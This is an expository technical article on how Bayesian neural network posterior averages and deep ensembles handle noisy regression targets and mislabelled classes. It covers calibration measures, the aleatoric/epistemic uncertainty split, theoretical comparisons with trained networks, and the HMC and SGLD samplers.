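# Bayesian Neural Network Ensembles and Noisy Training Targets: Calibration and Generalisation

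## Noisy targets, posterior samples and calibration

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Training sets the weights so that the network's outputs match known answers, called targets. Ordinary training produces one set of weights, while Bayesian training produces a probability distribution over weights. David MacKay and Radford Neal developed this approach for neural networks in the 1990s. It starts with a prior distribution and uses the data to update it to a posterior. A Bayesian neural network then predicts by averaging the outputs of many networks drawn from the posterior.

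Training targets are often wrong. A laboratory assay gives a slightly different number each time a chemist runs it, and an annotator labels a wolf as a dog. A large network can fit such errors as readily as the real pattern, and many different sets of weights may fit a noisy data set about equally well. Averaging their predictions, instead of using only one set, might give more accurate predictions and better calibrated probabilities. The rest of the subject concerns when it does.

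### Kinds of target noise

The standard model for numerical targets is yᵢ = f(xᵢ) + εᵢ, where f is the true function, xᵢ is the input and εᵢ is the error in the target. *How to Evaluate Uncertainty Estimates in Machine Learning for Regression?* (Sluijterman, Cator and Heskes, 2021) distinguishes homoscedastic from heteroscedastic noise. Homoscedastic noise has the same distribution at every input, as when a thermometer's readings scatter by 0.2 degrees whatever the temperature. The distribution of heteroscedastic noise changes with the input, as when an assay's readings scatter more at high concentrations.

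Most experiments assume that the error is Gaussian. Kolmar and Grulke (2021), in *The effect of noise on the predictive limit of QSAR models*, defend this choice for chemical measurements on the grounds that the error is the sum of many small independent influences, and is therefore roughly Gaussian by the central limit theorem. Repeating each measurement would show how large the noise is, but chemists seldom do so. Kolmar and Grulke cite a pharmaceutical collection in which 87% of 358,523 measurements had a single replicate. The modeller therefore usually has to estimate the noise level from the same data that train the network.

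Systematic bias shifts targets in one direction, and averaging repeated readings reduces random error but not this bias. If every thermometer used to collect the training data reads one degree high, the network learns f(x) + 1, and the shift can't be detected from the data alone. As Kolmar and Grulke point out, a quantum-chemical calculation has no random error because it always returns the same number, but its approximations can still move the result away from the true value.

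Noise in class labels means that some examples are labelled with the wrong class. A transition matrix T describes this noise, where Tᵢⱼ is the probability that an example of true class i has label j. *Learning from Noisy Labels with Deep Neural Networks* (2020) defines uniform (or symmetric) noise at rate τ with c classes as noise that leaves a label correct with probability 1 − τ and changes it to each wrong class with probability τ/(c − 1). Under class-dependent (or asymmetric) noise, some confusions are more likely than others. *Robustness to Label Noise Depends on the Shape of the Noise Distribution* (2022) measures the spread of such noise by the number of wrong labels each true class can receive. Instance-dependent noise, which is more realistic, also varies with the individual example, so a blurred photograph is more likely to be mislabelled than a sharp one.

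Published noise rates need careful reading because a second convention exists. *Benchmarking Real-World Medical Image Classification with Noisy Labels* (2025) describes symmetric noise as a random choice among all classes, including the true one. With ten classes, redrawing 40% of the labels this way makes only 36% of all labels wrong.

Uniform label noise is easy to create in an experiment but uncommon in practice. Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, had people check suspicious labels in ten popular data sets and found mainly systematic mislabelling, where a tiger, for example, is much more likely to be labelled a cheetah than a CD player.

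Input noise moves a data point sideways rather than up or down. This changes the apparent target by roughly the slope of f times the input error, so the damage is greatest where f is steep. In a straight-line fit, random target noise leaves the estimated slope correct on average, while random input noise flattens it. A likelihood that allows only for target errors does not correct this bias.

### From one set of weights to a posterior average

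Let D be the training data and w one full set of weights. Bayes' rule gives

p(w|D) ∝ p(D|w) p(w).

The prior p(w) is the distribution of the weights before any data are observed. The likelihood p(D|w) is the probability of the observed targets if the true weights were w. It includes the noise model, which is an assumption about how targets scatter around the network's output.

Ordinary training already relies on a noise model, usually without mention. Suppose the targets scatter around the network output f_w(x) with Gaussian noise of constant variance σ². For N independent examples,

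log p(D|w) = −(1/(2σ²)) Σ (yᵢ − f_w(xᵢ))² − (N/2) log(2πσ²).

With σ fixed, the last term does not depend on w, so minimising the squared error is equivalent to maximising the likelihood. *Scalable Bayesian Uncertainty Quantification for Neural Network Potentials* (Thaler, Doehner and Zavadlav, 2022) uses this equivalence to turn a standard loss for molecular energies into a Bayesian model. A Gaussian prior adds a penalty on the squared weights, known as weight decay. Minimising the squared error and this penalty together still yields a point estimate, a single set of weights.

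The noise level σ drops out of the minimisation in plain least squares, but in the posterior it sets how strongly the data count relative to the prior. Halving σ multiplies the penalty on every misfit by four, and the posterior contracts around weights that follow the targets closely. If the assumed noise is too small, the posterior concentrates on weights that fit the errors in the targets as well as the signal.

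The usual loss for class labels is cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the network assigns to the given label. This is also a negative log-likelihood. Its noise model treats the label as a draw from the network's output probabilities. It does not account separately for annotators' mistakes unless the modeller adds a transition matrix.

A prediction for a new input x weighs every set of weights by its posterior probability. The exact calculation is an integral over millions of dimensions. Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues (2021), in *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?*, approximate it, as is standard, with M posterior samples:

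p(y|x,D) ≈ (1/M) Σ p(y|x,wᵢ), with each wᵢ drawn from p(w|D).

The samples count equally because more probable regions of weight space already supply more of them. Suppose three sampled networks give a photograph probabilities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3 of showing a dog. The posterior average is 0.6. A point estimate resembling the first network would have given 0.9, without showing that other networks, similarly plausible given the data, disagree. Drawing samples that truly follow the posterior is difficult, and many studies instead use approximations that need less computation.

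A deep ensemble uses the same averaging formula, but the modeller trains each network independently by ordinary loss minimisation, starting from different random weights. The networks tend to settle in different regions of good fit, but not necessarily in proportion to posterior probability. Thaler and colleagues note that most authors class the method as non-Bayesian, while Andrew Gordon Wilson and Pavel Izmailov have argued that it is a rough Bayesian average. A deep ensemble is simple and takes relatively little compute, so if it achieves the same gain over one network as posterior sampling does, that gain is weak evidence for posterior sampling.

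### Splitting the predictive variance

With many networks in hand, a modeller can ask where the spread in a prediction comes from. Let sample i predict mean μᵢ and noise variance σᵢ², and let μ̄ be the average of the means. The law of total variance then gives, in the sample form that Haußmann, Winterhalder and Ubiali (2026), in *Uncertainty in Physics and AI*, set out,

total variance = (1/M) Σ σᵢ² + (1/M) Σ (μᵢ − μ̄)².

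The first term is aleatoric uncertainty, the randomness in the targets themselves, which more data of the same kind cannot remove. The second is epistemic uncertainty, the variation in predictions across plausible networks, which shrinks with more data. *Decomposition of Uncertainty in Bayesian Deep Learning for Efficient and Risk-sensitive Learning* (2017) worked out this split for Bayesian neural networks, along with an entropy-based version.

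Uncertainty about a class label splits in the same way. If θ is one sample's probability for a class, *Label-wise Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification* (2024) uses the average of θ(1 − θ) as the aleatoric part and the variance of θ as the epistemic part. For the dog photograph, these are 0.18 and 0.06. They add up to 0.24, the variance of a yes-or-no outcome with probability 0.6 (0.6 × 0.4).

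The split between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty depends on the model. Haußmann and colleagues give the example of a die roll, which is random only for a model that does not track the die's exact motion. The aleatoric term also combines real variability with recording errors, so a large value does not show that the targets are wrong. Neither term includes systematic bias. In molecular simulations, Thaler and colleagues found that both a small-batch posterior sampler and a deep ensemble captured aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty reliably but missed systematic error.

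### Measuring calibration

Predictions are calibrated if their probabilities match observed frequencies. For example, it should rain on about 70% of the days with a 70% forecast of rain. Three measures are common in the literature.

Log-likelihood on test data is the average logarithm of the probability, or probability density, that the model assigned to the observed outcomes. It is a strictly proper score, meaning that only the true distribution maximises it in expectation. But Sluijterman and colleagues point out that a method can raise its log-likelihood by estimating f better even while its estimate of uncertainty gets worse.

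Expected calibration error (ECE) groups test predictions of similar confidence, measures the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and averages the gaps, weighted by group size. For example, if 60 of 100 predictions have a confidence of 0.90 and 48 of those 60 are right, their accuracy is 0.80 and the gap is 0.10. If the other 40 have a confidence of 0.60 and 26 are right, their accuracy is 0.65 and the gap is 0.05. The ECE is then 0.6 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.08, or 8%.

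The first group in that example was overconfident and the second underconfident, but ECE doesn't distinguish between the two. This matters a good deal when labels are noisy. In *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need* (2026), single classifiers trained on clean labels had an ECE of 7.0%, and one trained with 10% uniform label noise had a similar ECE of 6.4%. But average confidence was 6.6 points above accuracy with clean labels and 4.6 points below it with 10% noise. At 40% noise, it was 24.3 points below. Each noise level had only one run, and the post-training adjustment of confidence also used corrupted labels, so the size of the effect from training alone is uncertain.

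For numerical predictions, calibration can be checked by interval coverage, the share of observed values that fall inside their predicted intervals. If a method gives 90% intervals for 200 test points and 170 of the observed values fall inside, coverage is 85% and the intervals are somewhat too narrow. Overall coverage can be close to the target even when individual intervals are the wrong width. Sluijterman and colleagues simulated noise whose size varied with the input and put a constant-width 68% interval around the prediction. Coverage was 65%, though the interval was too wide for some inputs and too narrow for others.

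### Clean and noisy test targets

All of these measures compare predictions with test targets, which may contain errors too. Testing against noisy targets measures how well the method predicts the next recorded value, which is what someone forecasting tomorrow's instrument reading needs to know. A physicist who wants the law behind the readings needs to know how well the method recovers the truth, which a test against clean targets measures.

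If the test noise is random with standard deviation σ and independent of the predictions, the squared error against the noisy targets equals, on average, the true squared error plus σ². For example, if σ is 1 and two methods have true root-mean-square errors of 0.3 and 0.6, they score about 1.04 and 1.17 against noisy targets. The better method still scores better on average, but the twofold difference has shrunk to 12%, small enough for chance to reverse it in a modest test set.

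Heid, McGill and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Uncertainty in Machine Learning for Chemistry*, showed the effect with a synthetic, noise-free set of molecular enthalpies. They added Gaussian noise of 1 kcal/mol to the training targets, then tested the same trained model against both clean and noisy values. Its error against the clean values kept falling as the training set grew, but it appeared less accurate against the noisy ones. Kolmar and Grulke ran a similar comparison with common algorithms for predicting molecular properties. According to *Improved Machine Learning Predictions of EC50s Using Uncertainty Estimation from Dose–Response Data*, they found that a model's predictions can contain less error than its training data.

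A prediction interval for the next observation is wider than an interval for the true value f(x) because it also includes noise. With an epistemic standard deviation of 0.5 and a noise standard deviation of 1.2, the 95% interval for f(x) is the prediction ± 1.0, and the one for an observation is ± 2.5. When noise dominates, coverage of noisy targets is almost useless for checking the epistemic part.

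Sluijterman and colleagues gave an example in which coverage of noisy test values is misleading. They compared networks trained independently on resampled data with Monte Carlo dropout, which approximates posterior sampling with little compute by switching off random units at prediction time. The 80% intervals covered 86.8% of noisy test values for the resampled networks and 83.1% for dropout, so dropout looked better calibrated. The resampled networks looked better when compared against the true function. Their intervals were wider where training data were scarce, as they should be, while dropout's were narrower there.

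With class labels, the ranking can reverse, even with unlimited test data. Suppose there are ten classes, each photograph has one obvious true class, and uniform noise changes 40% of the labels. Classifier A gives the true class a probability of 0.6 and spreads the rest evenly, while classifier B gives it 1.0. Both always choose the right class, so their predictions match 60% of the noisy test labels. A therefore has an ECE of zero on noisy labels and B has an ECE of 40%. On clean labels, these values are swapped.

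Classifier A is what ordinary training aims at. Olmin and Lindsten (2021), in *Robustness and Reliability When Training With Noisy Labels*, proved that with K classes and flip probability ω, cross-entropy training on unlimited data leads a flexible model from the clean probabilities g(x) to

(1 − ωK/(K − 1)) g(x) + ω/(K − 1).

The most probable class stays the same as long as ω is below (K − 1)/K, so predictions stay accurate but become less confident. In the two-class example with 20% of training labels flipped, accuracy on clean test data was 0.984, against 0.992 after clean training, but the predictions were visibly less certain. A posterior average built on the same likelihood approaches the same limit, so even perfect sampling of the weights does not make it calibrated for clean labels.

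Recalibrating a trained classifier with noisy labels can worsen its calibration. Hanada and Futami (2026), in *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels*, adjusted the probabilities of trained classifiers using labels from simulated annotators. On a census data set about income, a simple adjustment towards the averaged annotations raised the ECE against the original labels from 6.6% to 9.2%. An adjustment that first corrected for the annotators' estimated error rates lowered it to 0.8%. With real human labels for photographs, the uncorrected adjustment improved the ECE against the annotators' votes from 2.8% to 0.5% but worsened it against the reference labels. A larger noisy test set would not have exposed the problem, because it would only have given a more precise estimate of the ECE against the noisy labels.

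Standard test sets contain wrong labels. Northcutt and colleagues estimated that an average of at least 3.3% of labels were wrong across their ten data sets, with 0.54% wrong in CIFAR-10 and 5.85% in CIFAR-100, two collections of small photographs used in many Bayesian experiments. Correcting the errors did not change the overall ranking of models on the benchmarks they examined. On the mislabelled examples alone, larger models did better than smaller ones against the original labels and worse against the corrected labels. *Active label cleaning for improved dataset quality under resource constraints* (2021), however, reports that when 40% of evaluation labels were wrong, the ranking of models depended strongly on how the errors arose. It recommends cleaning the evaluation set before the training set.

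Bayesian averaging can therefore be evaluated against the true values or classes, or against future noisy observations. In either case, the question for a given kind and amount of noise in the training targets is whether the posterior average comes closer to them than a point estimate does, with probabilities and intervals that match them. A method can succeed in either case and fail in the other, and the baseline to beat in both is a deep ensemble.

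## What averaging gains when the noise model is correct

The simplest example has one unknown number and no network. Suppose a chemist measures a constant θ drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, written N(0,1). Each measurement is yᵢ = θ + εᵢ, where the noise εᵢ is also drawn from N(0,1). The chemist knows both distributions, so the prior and the noise model are correct.

After n measurements with average ȳ, the posterior for θ is normal, with mean nȳ/(n + 1) and variance 1/(n + 1). The prior has the same effect as one extra measurement with a value of 0. The predictive variance for the next measurement is the aleatoric part, from the noise, plus the epistemic part, from uncertainty about θ:

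1 + 1/(n + 1).

A correct 95% interval is the posterior mean ± 1.96 √(1 + 1/(n + 1)). Treating the posterior mean as if it were θ drops the 1/(n + 1) term and gives a shorter interval, the posterior mean ± 1.96. The true coverage of the shorter interval, averaged over values of θ from the prior, is the probability that an N(0,1) variable falls within ± 1.96/√(1 + 1/(n + 1)).

| Measurements (n) | Predictive variance | Correct 95% interval | Coverage of ± 1.96 |
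|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.50 | ± 2.40 | 89.0% |
| 4 | 1.20 | ± 2.15 | 92.6% |
| 100 | 1.01 | ± 1.97 | 94.9% |

The shortfall is modest even after one measurement, because most of the uncertainty about the next reading comes from noise. The difference is much larger for θ. After one measurement, the correct 95% interval for θ is ± 1.39, while a point estimate alone gives no interval.

### Linear regression and neural networks

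In linear regression the output is f_w(x) = wᵀx. Give each weight an N(0, τ²) prior and each target Gaussian noise of variance σ². The posterior is again normal, and its mean ŵ is the set of weights that minimises

Σ (yᵢ − wᵀxᵢ)² + (σ²/τ²) ‖w‖².

This is ridge regression, or least squares with weight decay, and the strength of the penalty is the ratio of noise variance to prior variance. A normal distribution peaks at its mean, so the regularised point estimate and the posterior mean are the same set of weights. Because the output is linear in w, averaging the outputs of many posterior samples also gives ŵᵀx, the same prediction as a point estimate with the right penalty.

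In a linear model with Gaussian noise, averaging over the posterior changes only the prediction intervals, not the mean prediction. If σ² is the noise variance and S is the posterior covariance matrix of the weights, the predictive variance at x is σ² + xᵀSx, whereas a point estimate includes only σ². For a line through the origin with an N(0,1) prior on its slope, noise variance 1 and four measurements at x = 1, the posterior variance of the slope is 1/5. The predictive variance is therefore 1.2 at x = 1 and 1 + 25/5 = 6 at x = 5. The point estimate's nominal 95% interval, ±1.96 around its prediction, covers 92.6% of new measurements at x = 1 but only 58% at x = 5, far from the data.

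In a network with nonlinear hidden units, the predictions can differ too. The posterior over the weights is no longer normal, so its peak and mean may be far apart, and the average of many outputs is not the output of the average weights. For example, a single hidden unit with the ReLU activation computes f_w(x) = max(0, wx). If half the posterior probability lies close to w = −1 and half close to w = 1, the posterior average at x = 1 is 0.5. The average weight is 0, which gives an output of 0, and an optimiser that settles on one of the peaks gives 0 or 1. If the true output is equally likely to be 0 or 1, the expected squared error is 0.25 for the posterior average and 0.5 for either peak.

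The posterior average is the best possible prediction here, and the reason is general. Let m(x) be the posterior mean of the true function f at x. For any prediction a,

E[(f(x) − a)² | D] = Var(f(x) | D) + (a − m(x))².

The first term is the same for every method, and the second is zero only when a = m(x). Under a correct model, therefore, no method that uses the same data has a lower expected squared error than the posterior average, and any other prediction adds its squared distance from that average to the error. This distance is zero for ridge regression with the right penalty, and its square is 0.25 in the ReLU example.

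A similar result holds for predicted probabilities. The averaged distribution p(y|x,D) has the highest expected log-likelihood on the next target, and any other distribution falls short by its Kullback–Leibler divergence from p, a measure of how much two distributions differ. This applies to class labels as well as numbers, provided the noise model contains the right transition matrix.

### How many posterior samples are enough

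In practice the modeller averages a limited number s of posterior samples. The extra error from using only s samples follows from a property of correct models. If the true weights are drawn from the prior and the data are generated from those weights, then the distribution of the true weights given the data is, by definition, the posterior. The true function is therefore statistically indistinguishable from the posterior samples, which physicists call the Nishimori identity.

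Write f⁰ for the true function and f¹, …, fˢ for the sampled ones. Given the data, all of them are independent draws from one distribution with mean m. Let V be the variance of that distribution, averaged over inputs and data sets. The full posterior average misses the truth only because f⁰ differs from m, so its expected squared error is V. An average f̄ of s samples also differs from m, with variance V/s. The two deviations are independent, so

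E(f̄ − f⁰)² = E(f̄ − m)² + E(f⁰ − m)² = V/s + V = (1 + 1/s)V.

Suppose V = 0.02 and the noise variance is 0.1. Testing against noisy targets adds 0.1 to every error.

| Prediction | Error against the clean function | Error against noisy targets |
|---|---|---|
| One posterior sample | 0.040 | 0.140 |
| Average of ten | 0.022 | 0.122 |
| Full posterior average | 0.020 | 0.120 |

Averaging ten independent samples gives 90% of the improvement that the full average has over one sample. Successive states of a real sampler are correlated, so averaging ten of them usually helps less than averaging ten independent samples.

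The factor of two compares the full average with a single posterior sample, which is not what ordinary training produces. A posterior sample includes random variation in every direction that the data do not fully determine. An optimiser may avoid that variation, as ridge regression does, and reach an error of V, or it may find a poor fit and do worse than 2V. Theory alone does not show which happens in a neural network.

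### Networks that learn from another network's noisy outputs

Barbier, Camilli and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical physics of deep learning*, compared posterior samples with trained networks in a setting where the model is correct by construction. A target network with random weights computes an output for each random input, and Gaussian noise of known variance is added to these outputs to make the training targets. A second network with the same architecture learns from the noisy targets. Its prior and noise model match the process that generated the data, but it is not given the target network's weights. The errors below are squared errors against the clean outputs.

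The number of hidden units grows in proportion to the input dimension d, and the numbers of weights and training examples both grow as d². In one experiment, the inputs had 200 dimensions and the target had 100 hidden units, which gave it 20,000 hidden weights. The training set had 160,000 examples.

The replica method, a technique from statistical physics that is not fully rigorous, gives a formula for the error of the exact posterior average in very large networks. The formula predicts two kinds of solution. In the first, the network learns combinations of the target's weights without matching any individual hidden unit, and the result is roughly the best quadratic approximation to the target. Barbier and colleagues call this the universal solution because its error does not depend on the distribution of the target's hidden weights. In the second, the specialised solution, the network's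 hidden units line up with the target's, and the error is lower. This solution dominates above a critical amount of data. Hidden units with large output weights line up first because they affect the targets most.

To test the formula, they drew posterior samples with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC), a sampler that uses gradients to make long moves through weight space and corrects them with an accept-or-reject step. With noise variance 0.1 and chains started from the target's own weights, which is possible only in a simulation, the errors followed the predicted curve for the specialised solution. When the chains started from random weights and the target's output weights were all equal, HMC soon reached the universal error, and the time it needed to escape grew exponentially with d.

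A further check tested the Nishimori identity directly. If the true function behaves like another posterior sample, two independent chains should differ from each other as much as either differs from the truth. After enough steps they did, whether the chains started at random or at the target. But the chains that started at random had reached only the universal solution, at an amount of data where the specialised solution dominates. A sampler can therefore pass this check without having reached the full posterior.

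On 50,000 test inputs, the target's output and the part of a posterior sample's output unrelated to it also followed the normal distributions that the theory predicts. HMC agreed with the error formula on more realistic inputs too, images of handwritten digits shrunk to 12 × 12 pixels, except when there were few examples. A random network still generated the targets, so the noise model remained correct.

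Most of the HMC errors in the paper are calculated as half the squared error of one sample. This calculation assumes the (1 + 1/s) rule, so these errors don't test it. One experiment, with ReLU units and a noise variance of 0.03, averaged the outputs of several samples. From random starts, the error of an average of s samples settled at (1 + 1/s) times the universal error, which matches the rule.

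#### Comparison with ADAM

The same study trained networks with ADAM, a standard gradient-based optimiser, to minimise the squared error without regularisation. Adding weight decay gave similar results overall. With ReLU units, ADAM's error levelled off at twice the universal error. A single posterior sample from the universal solution has this same error, and averaging many such samples would halve it.

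A wider network achieved much of the same gain without explicit averaging. With 500 hidden units, five times as many as the target, a single ADAM-trained network reached 1.2 times the universal error, similar to an average of five posterior samples. Barbier and colleagues suggest that ADAM in effect finds five separate sets of weights, which the output layer combines. If so, a comparison between a posterior average and a single network depends heavily on that network's width.

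With the S-shaped activation tanh(2x), ADAM's error levelled off close to the universal error, so one trained network did about as well as the full average over the universal solution. A single sample from that solution had nearly twice the trained network's error.

Barbier and colleagues attribute the difference to the quadratic part of the activation, which ReLU has and tanh lacks. A tanh network whose hidden units have not aligned with the target's can learn only the linear part of the target. It then behaves like a linear model fitted to noisy linear data, where a point estimate can equal the posterior mean. For tanh(2x), their formulas give the target's output a variance of 0.635, of which the linear part accounts for 0.532. A prediction that captures only the linear part therefore has an error of 0.103. A posterior sample has the same total variance as the target, so it also has a nonlinear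 part, unrelated to the target's, which doubles the error to 0.206. Averaging samples cancels these unrelated parts, and ADAM's solution seems to contain little of them to begin with.

For ReLU, the network can also learn some of the quadratic part before it aligns with the target, and ADAM then performs worse than averaging. This explanation is plausible, and earlier work found a similar gap for purely quadratic activations. However, the theory describes the posterior and does not derive where ADAM stops. The comparison of ReLU with tanh used a noise variance of only 0.0001, so it shows little about tanh networks with substantially noisy targets. The ReLU result has broader support because the experiment with wider networks used a variance of 0.03.

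*Statistical mechanics of extensive-width Bayesian neural networks near interpolation* (Barbier, Camilli and colleagues, 2025), a companion paper from earlier in the year, tested both activations at a noise variance of 0.1. ADAM with ReLU units and equal output weights again performed about as well as one posterior sample from the universal solution. With tanh, ADAM's error was more than twice that of a posterior sample, even though stopping its training at the lowest test error gave it an advantage. The two papers' tanh results are compatible because HMC reached different solutions. In the companion paper, HMC found the specialised solution even from random starts, so ADAM was compared with a much better fit.

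The result was similar with two hidden layers of tanh units. From random starts, HMC found a solution whose first layer aligned with the target's, while ADAM stayed at the universal error even though its data had less noise (variance 0.0001, against 0.2 for HMC). In these cases, the advantage of posterior sampling came from finding better weights. Averaging reduces the error further, but the two effects can't be separated using only the final error of a posterior average.

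At a noise variance of 0.1, the posterior average also had a lower error than a random-feature model, which fixes its hidden weights at random and fits only the output weights by ridge regression. The random-feature model had about three times as many adjustable weights as the Bayesian network and used a penalty chosen by cross-validation. The HMC chains started close to the target's weights, so the result is the best that exact averaging could achieve. Much of the gap probably arises because the Bayesian network can adapt its hidden units, which a single trained network can also do.

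### When a regularised point estimate is just as good

With fewer examples, networks behave like linear models whatever their activation. In *Optimal Learning of Deep Random Networks of Extensive-width*, Cui, Zdeborová and Krzakala (2023) studied targets generated by random networks with one or more hidden layers, when the number of examples grows in proportion to d rather than d². They derived the Bayes-optimal error, which is the expected error of the exact posterior average and the lowest any method can achieve on average over targets and data sets. They then compared it with the errors of several point estimates.

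So few examples reveal only the linear part of the target, and the rest acts as extra noise. The Bayes-optimal error is the same as for the linear target

y = √ρ uᵀx/√d + √r ξ,

where u is a vector of N(0,1) weights, ξ is N(0,1) noise, ρ is the strength of the linear part, and r is the variance of the target noise plus that of the nonlinear part. Ridge regression with a penalty of r/ρ reaches this error exactly in the limit of large networks. The penalty is the same noise-to-signal ratio as in ordinary Bayesian linear regression, except that the nonlinear part of the target now counts as noise.

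For one hidden layer of tanh(2x) units, r/ρ rises from 0.103/0.532 = 0.19 with clean targets to 0.203/0.532 = 0.38 when the targets have Gaussian noise of variance 0.1. Noisier targets need a stronger penalty, and a point estimate that keeps the penalty for clean targets no longer matches the posterior average.

Kernel regression, which fits a linear model to a fixed and very large set of nonlinear features, also matches the optimum with its best penalty. The nonlinear features themselves regularise the fit, sometimes too strongly. In one example, Cui and colleagues found that the best explicit penalty was negative, at about −0.24. Random-feature models of finite width had a higher error than the optimum even with their best penalty. So did neural networks about twice as wide as the target, trained by gradient descent with weight decay.

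In classification, neither method matched the optimal error rate exactly, but logistic regression came within about 0.0001 of it and ridge regression on the class labels came within about 0.001. These results are for clean labels. The regression formulas include Gaussian target noise, but the plotted comparisons with point estimates also used clean targets.

The derivation relies on a conjecture that the outputs of different posterior samples are jointly normal. Barbier and colleagues report that this conjecture was later proved for networks with one hidden layer. In simulations with 1,000 input dimensions, the error of a posterior sampler for ReLU networks agreed well with the prediction.

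Methods with equal squared error can still give different prediction intervals. For the tanh(2x) target with a noise variance of 0.1 and as many examples as input dimensions, the equivalent linear model has a noise variance r of 0.20. The standard formula for Bayesian linear regression adds a variance of 0.24 from uncertainty about the fitted weights. A nominal 95% interval that allows only for the noise therefore covers about 81% of new targets. Because the model is linear, the modeller could calculate the missing variance without sampling, but ridge regression does not supply it automatically.

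The match also ends when the number of examples approaches d². Cui and colleagues ran simulations with clean targets from a network with 30 input dimensions and 20 hidden units. Kernel regression could learn only a quadratic approximation to the target, and ridge regression only a linear one. A neural network trained with ADAM reached a squared error of about 0.00001, roughly a thousand times lower than kernel regression's. This shows an advantage of flexible models over rigid ones, but it isn't evidence for averaging because the best result came from a single trained network.

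### What a correct model assumes

The right noise distribution is not enough to make the posterior average optimal. In these theoretical studies, the fitted network had the same architecture as the target, the prior was the distribution that had generated the target's weights, and the noise model had the right variance as well as the right form. The noise was also independent across examples. The predictions must also come from the actual posterior, which samplers often fail to reach. A chemist with a set of assay results can't be sure of any of these conditions, and an incorrect noise model can remove or reverse the advantage of averaging.

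Some errors in the prior do little harm. Barbier and colleagues ran HMC with a Gaussian prior on targets whose hidden weights were all +1 or −1. The sampler reached the same universal error as before, because that error depends only on the mean and variance of the hidden weights. Once the hidden units start to line up with the target's, the error depends on the full distribution of the weights.

Even with a correct model, the posterior average is best only on average over the possible true values of θ. After a single measurement y in the chemist's example, the posterior mean is y/2. Its expected squared error is 0.5, against 1 for the raw measurement, but the raw measurement is closer to θ in about 35% of cases. For example, if θ is 0.9 and y is 1.0, the posterior mean is off by 0.4 and the raw measurement by 0.1.

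The advantage also does not hold for every fixed value of θ. For a given θ, the expected squared error of y/2 is (θ² + 1)/4, which is greater than 1 when θ is above 1.73 or below −1.73. These values have a prior probability of about 8%. The coverage of the correct 95% interval also varies with θ, from 97% of new measurements when θ is 0 to 89% when θ is 2 and 79% when θ is 3. Averaged over the prior, the coverage is exactly 95%.

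In very large random networks this variation should be small. The theory of Barbier and colleagues assumes that nearly every target and data set gives almost the same error, and the simulations support the predictions derived from this assumption. The average error is then a good estimate of the error in a single case, provided that the target is typical of the prior. But outside a simulation there is only one true function, and it was not drawn from a Gaussian distribution over network weights.

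## How posterior samples are drawn and checked

Bayes' rule gives the posterior density of a set of weights only up to an unknown constant factor. Calculating that constant would take another integral over millions of dimensions. Markov chain Monte Carlo avoids this integral by building a chain of weight settings, each generated randomly from the one before. The update rule makes the chain spend time in each region of weight space, in the long run, in proportion to that region's posterior probability. The early part of the chain still depends on its starting point, so the modeller discards it as burn-in.

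### Hamiltonian Monte Carlo

HMC needs the function f(w) = log p(D|w) + log p(w), which contains the noise model and the prior, and the gradient of f. The modeller also chooses starting weights, a step size Δ and a trajectory length τ. The algorithm treats the weights as the position of a particle sliding over a landscape that is lowest where the posterior density is highest. One update has three parts:

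1. Draw a random momentum m, with one N(0,1) number for each weight.
2. Simulate the motion in τ/Δ "leapfrog" steps. Each step adds (Δ/2)∇f(w) to m, adds Δm to w, and then adds (Δ/2)∇f(w) to m again, using the gradient at the new position.
3. Accept the end point (w′, m′) with probability min{1, exp[f(w′) − f(w) + ½‖m‖² − ½‖m′‖²]}. After a rejection the chain stays at w, which counts again as a sample.

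For example, suppose the posterior of a single weight is N(0,1), so that f(w) = −w²/2 plus a constant. Starting from w = 1 and m = 0.5, one leapfrog step with Δ = 0.5 gives w = 1.125 and m = −0.031. The particle's energy, w²/2 + m²/2, rises from 0.625 to 0.633, so the acceptance probability is exp(−0.008), or about 99%. Exact motion would leave the energy unchanged, so the accept-or-reject step corrects for the finite step size, and HMC has no bias in the long run. A finite chain can still be wrong, because it may not have left the region where it started or may contain too few independent samples.

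HMC takes a lot of computation because every leapfrog step needs a gradient over the whole training set, which is about as much work as one epoch (one pass through the data) of ordinary training. Izmailov and colleagues set the trajectory length to πα/2, where α is the prior standard deviation of each weight. If the posterior were a Gaussian with this standard deviation in every direction, the simulated particle would complete a quarter of an oscillation and end at a point independent of its start. For a 20-layer image network on CIFAR-10, with a prior variance of 1/5 and a step size of 0.00001, a trajectory of this length took 70,248 leapfrog steps per sample.

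One such sample took about an hour on 512 of Google's TPU chips. Three chains, each with 50 burn-in and 240 retained samples, together used as much computation as 60 million epochs of training, while an ordinary network trained for 500 epochs. Larger steps would save time but lead to more rejections. In short test runs, the average acceptance probability fell from 72% at a step size of 0.00001 to 12.5% at 0.0005.

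### Stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics

Max Welling and Yee Whye Teh introduced SGLD in 2011 to avoid gradients over the full data set. It takes the same prior and noise model as HMC, together with a step size ε and a batch size B. One update draws B of the N training examples and computes

w ← w + (ε/2)[(N/B) Σ ∇log p(yᵢ|xᵢ,w) + ∇log p(w)] + √ε z,

where the sum covers the batch and z contains one N(0,1) number for each weight. Without z, this would be ordinary small-batch training with weight decay, which moves towards a peak of the posterior. The added noise keeps the weights moving around the region instead.

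SGLD samples are biased for two reasons. SGLD has no accept-or-reject step to correct the error from finite step sizes. The batch gradient also differs randomly from the full gradient, which adds noise that the update formula does not account for. This noise comes from the choice of examples in each batch, so it would exist even if every target were correct.

In the one-weight example, if the posterior is N(0,1) and the gradient noise has variance v, the two effects together make the long-run variance of the chain (1 + εv/4)/(1 − ε/4) instead of 1.

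| Step size ε | Variance with full gradients (v = 0) | Variance with batch gradients (v = 100) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 1.11 | 12.2 |
| 0.04 | 1.01 | 2.02 |
| 0.004 | 1.00 | 1.10 |

Small steps reduce the bias, but the chain then moves slowly and may cover only part of the posterior. SGLD can therefore overstate or understate the uncertainty. *Quality of Uncertainty Quantification for Bayesian Neural Network Inference* (Yao, Pan and colleagues, 2019) found that SGLD was too confident in small regression problems with Gaussian target noise. In one of them, nominal 95% intervals covered 75% of noisy test targets with SGLD and 86% with HMC. Even perfect sampling could have fallen short of 95%, because there was only one true function.

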